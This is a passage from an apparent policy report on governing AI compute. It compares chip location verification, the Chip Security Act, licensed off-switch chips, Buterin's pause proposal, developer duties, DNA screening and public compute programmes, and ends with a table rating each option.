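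The proof hides the customer's name only if nothing else reveals it. If she pays with an ordinary bank card, the provider will see her name anyway. The proof also doesn't show what she plans to do or whether she has lent her phone to someone else. China's market in registered phone cards suggests that some people would sell access to their credentials. If the customer is a company, the issuer itself would have to trace the company's owners and funding, and a proof based on a careless investigation would be worthless.

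Tracing a criminal also becomes harder. The phone could include an encrypted copy of the customer's name that only a court-approved office could read. This would help investigators, but the office would be able to identify any user, and users would have to trust it not to abuse that power.

The European Union is building part of the necessary system. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and banks and some other businesses must accept it a year later. The wallet lets people share selected facts, such as being over 18, without showing a whole document. Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, however, its main formats use signatures that an issuer and a provider could match by comparing records, as a group of cryptographers warned in 2024. The regulation encourages zero-knowledge proofs but doesn't require them.

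Google published free software in 2025 that can add such proofs to existing identity documents, so the mathematics is no longer the main obstacle. But the wallet's standard identity data don't include whether a person is under sanctions, so someone would have to start certifying that. Cloud companies outside Europe would have to accept the certification, and most people in the world would still have no wallet.

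### Chips that report where they are

Export officials can check whether a chip is still in the country it was sold to without knowing who uses it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of methods by a think tank, found that the most promising approach was to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a built-in key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so:

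distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Satellite navigation would be less reliable because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

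The servers would be cheap compared with the chips. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest annual total would buy only about 21 of the B300 servers discussed earlier.

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can do some of this. Nvidia first presented it as an optional way for data centres to monitor the performance, temperature and power use of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all were B300s, they would make up only about 2 percent of the computing power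 that Epoch AI counted worldwide in 2025, and the total has grown since.

Nvidia previously resisted such tracking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, the company had earlier said that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. In March, its industry association called mandatory tracking untested and potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a bill on the subject, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it.

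Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not announced a start date for the new requirement or said which chips it covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to a Tech Times article that Voltgrid News summarises. That would leave out the H100 and H200. The same article cites Georgetown University researchers who estimate that response-time checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

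A location check can't detect a remote user, though. A chip in Thailand would pass even while training a model for a Chinese company. A well-equipped smuggler might also be able to fake the location reports. Location checks are therefore useful against ordinary smuggling, but enforcing the remote access rule requires some other way to find out who is renting the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

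Congress is close to making some form of chip security compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. According to people familiar with the talks, cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

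The bill may lead to less tracking than its supporters hope. Under the version that a House committee approved in March, BIS could choose on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). BIS would need about ten more staff, costing $12 million through 2031. The commerce secretary could also waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that the bills changed very little in the final talks.

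*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the committee version for allowing "periodic" audits instead of requiring surprise inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection makes sense, especially if prosecutors are right that an inspector in the Super Micro case saw a warehouse full of replicas. The committee version would give the department a year to introduce the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Stronger requirements could take about four years.

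CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the act requires a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The committee version would let the Commerce Department keep a register of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. The register would mostly list companies. It would help officials trace missing chips, but also give them a detailed map of other countries' computing capacity.

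### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want chips to stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licences. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, Newsroom America reports.

In a typical design, the chip sends the authority a random number. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence with a computing allowance, perhaps 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about what an H100 can do in a week at 40 percent of its top speed. The chip checks the signature with a key fixed in its circuits and deducts each operation from the allowance. If a new licence does not arrive in time, the chip stops or slows down. One scheme Ansari describes would reduce the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

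The authority wouldn't need to know who was using the chip or for what. It could issue a licence to any registered data centre in a permitted country and leave the operator to deal with its customers. But some plans require identity checks as well as licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine licences with a chip registry, production limits and KYC checks, because they think the system would fail if any main part were missing.

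The necessary circuits could be small. Ansari discusses a design with 10,000 security blocks spread across the chip, each able to disable an essential function. The blocks would use up to 40,000 transistors each, or at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors in total. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, such as reading a secret key from the chip's power use. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips. Doing so on thousands would be very expensive, so Ansari considers a backdoor inserted at the factory the greater danger.

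The table shows how he rates the main hardware controls.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Controls |
|---|---|
| Usable today | Billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, closing cloud accounts, export controls |
| Needs engineering | KYC checks across providers, location checks by software, a chip registry |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters for FLOP, off-switches in the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model |
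| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs by several governments, communication limits built into chips |

Location checks have advanced since then, because Nvidia is beginning to require them. Off-switches are further away. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and older chips would still run without permission.

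Long development times could also make communication limits less effective. One proposal would restrict a chip to less than one gigabyte per second when it communicates outside an approved group. Pooled networks already train models over much slower connections, so the limit might no longer prevent much by the time such chips were common.

Unlike identity checks, licensing would also let whoever controls the signing key shut down another country's AI industry, including hospitals and banks that did nothing wrong. Ansari expects many governments to reject this. Even mild tracking proposals seem to have worried Chinese authorities, who questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Transformer notes that foreign customers could turn to Huawei instead.

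### Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and longtime advocate of decentralised technology, supports a version of this idea. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, he proposes building the ability to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Governments would use it if AI became dangerous faster than people could prepare. He would try legal liability for AI companies and users first, and turn to hardware only if liability looked too weak.

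Under Vitalik Buterin's scheme, every industrial AI chip would need signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the three bodies could not switch off only one country or company, and nobody would have to identify users. Consumer hardware would be exempt because Buterin does not want spy chips in people's laptops.

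This removes much of the danger of selective punishment. But if all three signatures are necessary, any one body can stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign. The pause would also affect harmless work as much as dangerous work, unless governments kept some exempt computers for hospitals and other essential services.

Cutting developers' computing power would delay them for only a limited time. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, developers would make up for a 90 percent cut in about 15 months and a 99 percent cut in about two and a half years. The delay could be longer, because developers need chips to test new methods and having fewer would probably slow that improvement. But such a cut would depend on off-switches and joint approval, two of the least mature controls in Ansari's study, so it could not help in an emergency in 2027.

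### Duties for developers

A government can also regulate the companies that develop powerful models instead of compute customers, who are far more numerous. California and the European Union already do this. These rules cover even a company that trains in its own data centre, which cloud providers' checks would miss. They give governments power over what a few large firms do, while a small developer can usually stay below the threshold at which the rules apply.

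Some developers could avoid the rules in the same way, and Ansari summarises several loopholes. A developer could fine-tune someone else's model, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let a modest model compute for longer before it answers. It could also train a very large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model below the threshold. A good law would therefore cover powerful models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

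Governments could also require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. This would do more to limit small-scale misuse than any check on compute, because a criminal can't adapt an unreleased model. But nobody can recall published weights, and a country with strict rules can't stop its residents from downloading a model released elsewhere.

A less drastic approach is to publish models that lack dangerous knowledge. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the material even when fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of it. That fine-tuning took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula, roughly a fortieth of what $1,000 buys at the prices used earlier. Someone with more data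 and patience might restore more of the knowledge. The models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

Restrictions on releasing model weights give regulators or developers a lot of influence over who can study and modify AI. A researcher in a poor country may lose more from a ban on releasing a model than from an identity check on large compute orders, because the ban takes away the model itself.

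### Checks closer to the harm

Someone who wants to make a virus eventually needs physical materials. A rule requiring DNA companies to screen orders would apply whether the customer used a rented cluster, a gaming card or no AI at all. It would still require identification, but only from people who buy DNA. Companies can already screen orders, but screening would have to be compulsory because voluntary screening did so badly in the test described earlier. The rule would also have to cover sellers of machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

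There is no similar supplier for fraud or hacking, so governments would have to rely more on defence. For example, a bank can confirm a large transfer through a second channel, which helps against a persuasive message no matter who wrote it or which model they used. Software companies can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. These measures are available now and don't require anyone to monitor AI users, but some victims won't install an update or will approve the fraudulent transfer anyway. They also offer little protection against abuse images, because making the image is itself a crime. Police and the companies that host the images would still have to find them and the people responsible.

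### Free compute for vetted projects

Public compute programmes ask applicants who they are and what they want to do, then give approved projects time on powerful computers. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024. In Europe, EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries, opened free access for small companies in 2025, with up to 50,000 GPU-hours for medium-sized projects. On H100s at 40 percent of their top speed, that would be about 7 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than INTELLECT-1's training used.

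These programmes don't prevent misuse on their own, since a criminal can choose not to apply. They are useful because they make identity checks elsewhere less harmful. A student who can't pass a cloud company's check may still be able to get chips through her university, where people already know her.

But an application reveals far more about a project than a rental does. A committee learns what the applicant wants to build and can reject the project for being unfashionable or politically awkward. Applicants often have to live or work in the region that pays for the computers, so people in countries without such a programme gain little. For them, a small anonymous rental may still be the only practical option.

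### How the options compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above and on the assumption that each measure works as designed. That assumption is optimistic for hardware that doesn't exist yet.

| Option | Privacy | Access for harmless users | Small misuse | Large projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered checks | High for small customers, low for large ones | Good | Almost none | Good, unless customers split their orders |
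| Privacy-preserving credentials | High if the payment is private too | Good for people with a digital ID | Little, beyond keeping out listed people | Moderate; company owners are hard to verify |
| Location reporting | High for remote users, lower for data centres | Good in permitted countries | None | Good against smuggling, none against remote rental |
| Chips that need permission | Depends on who gets a licence | At risk if the authority refuses | Almost none | Potentially strong, but years away |
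| Buterin's pause | High | Very poor during a pause | Little | Strong for a limited time, but years away |
| Duties on large developers | High for ordinary users | Good | Little | Good for known companies |
| Limits on releasing weights | High | Poor for people who need open models | Moderate for new models, none for old ones | Little |
| Supplier checks and better defences | High, except for buyers of dangerous materials | Good | Best of these options, but uneven | Moderate |
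| Public compute | Low for applicants | Better for those it accepts | None | None outside the programme |
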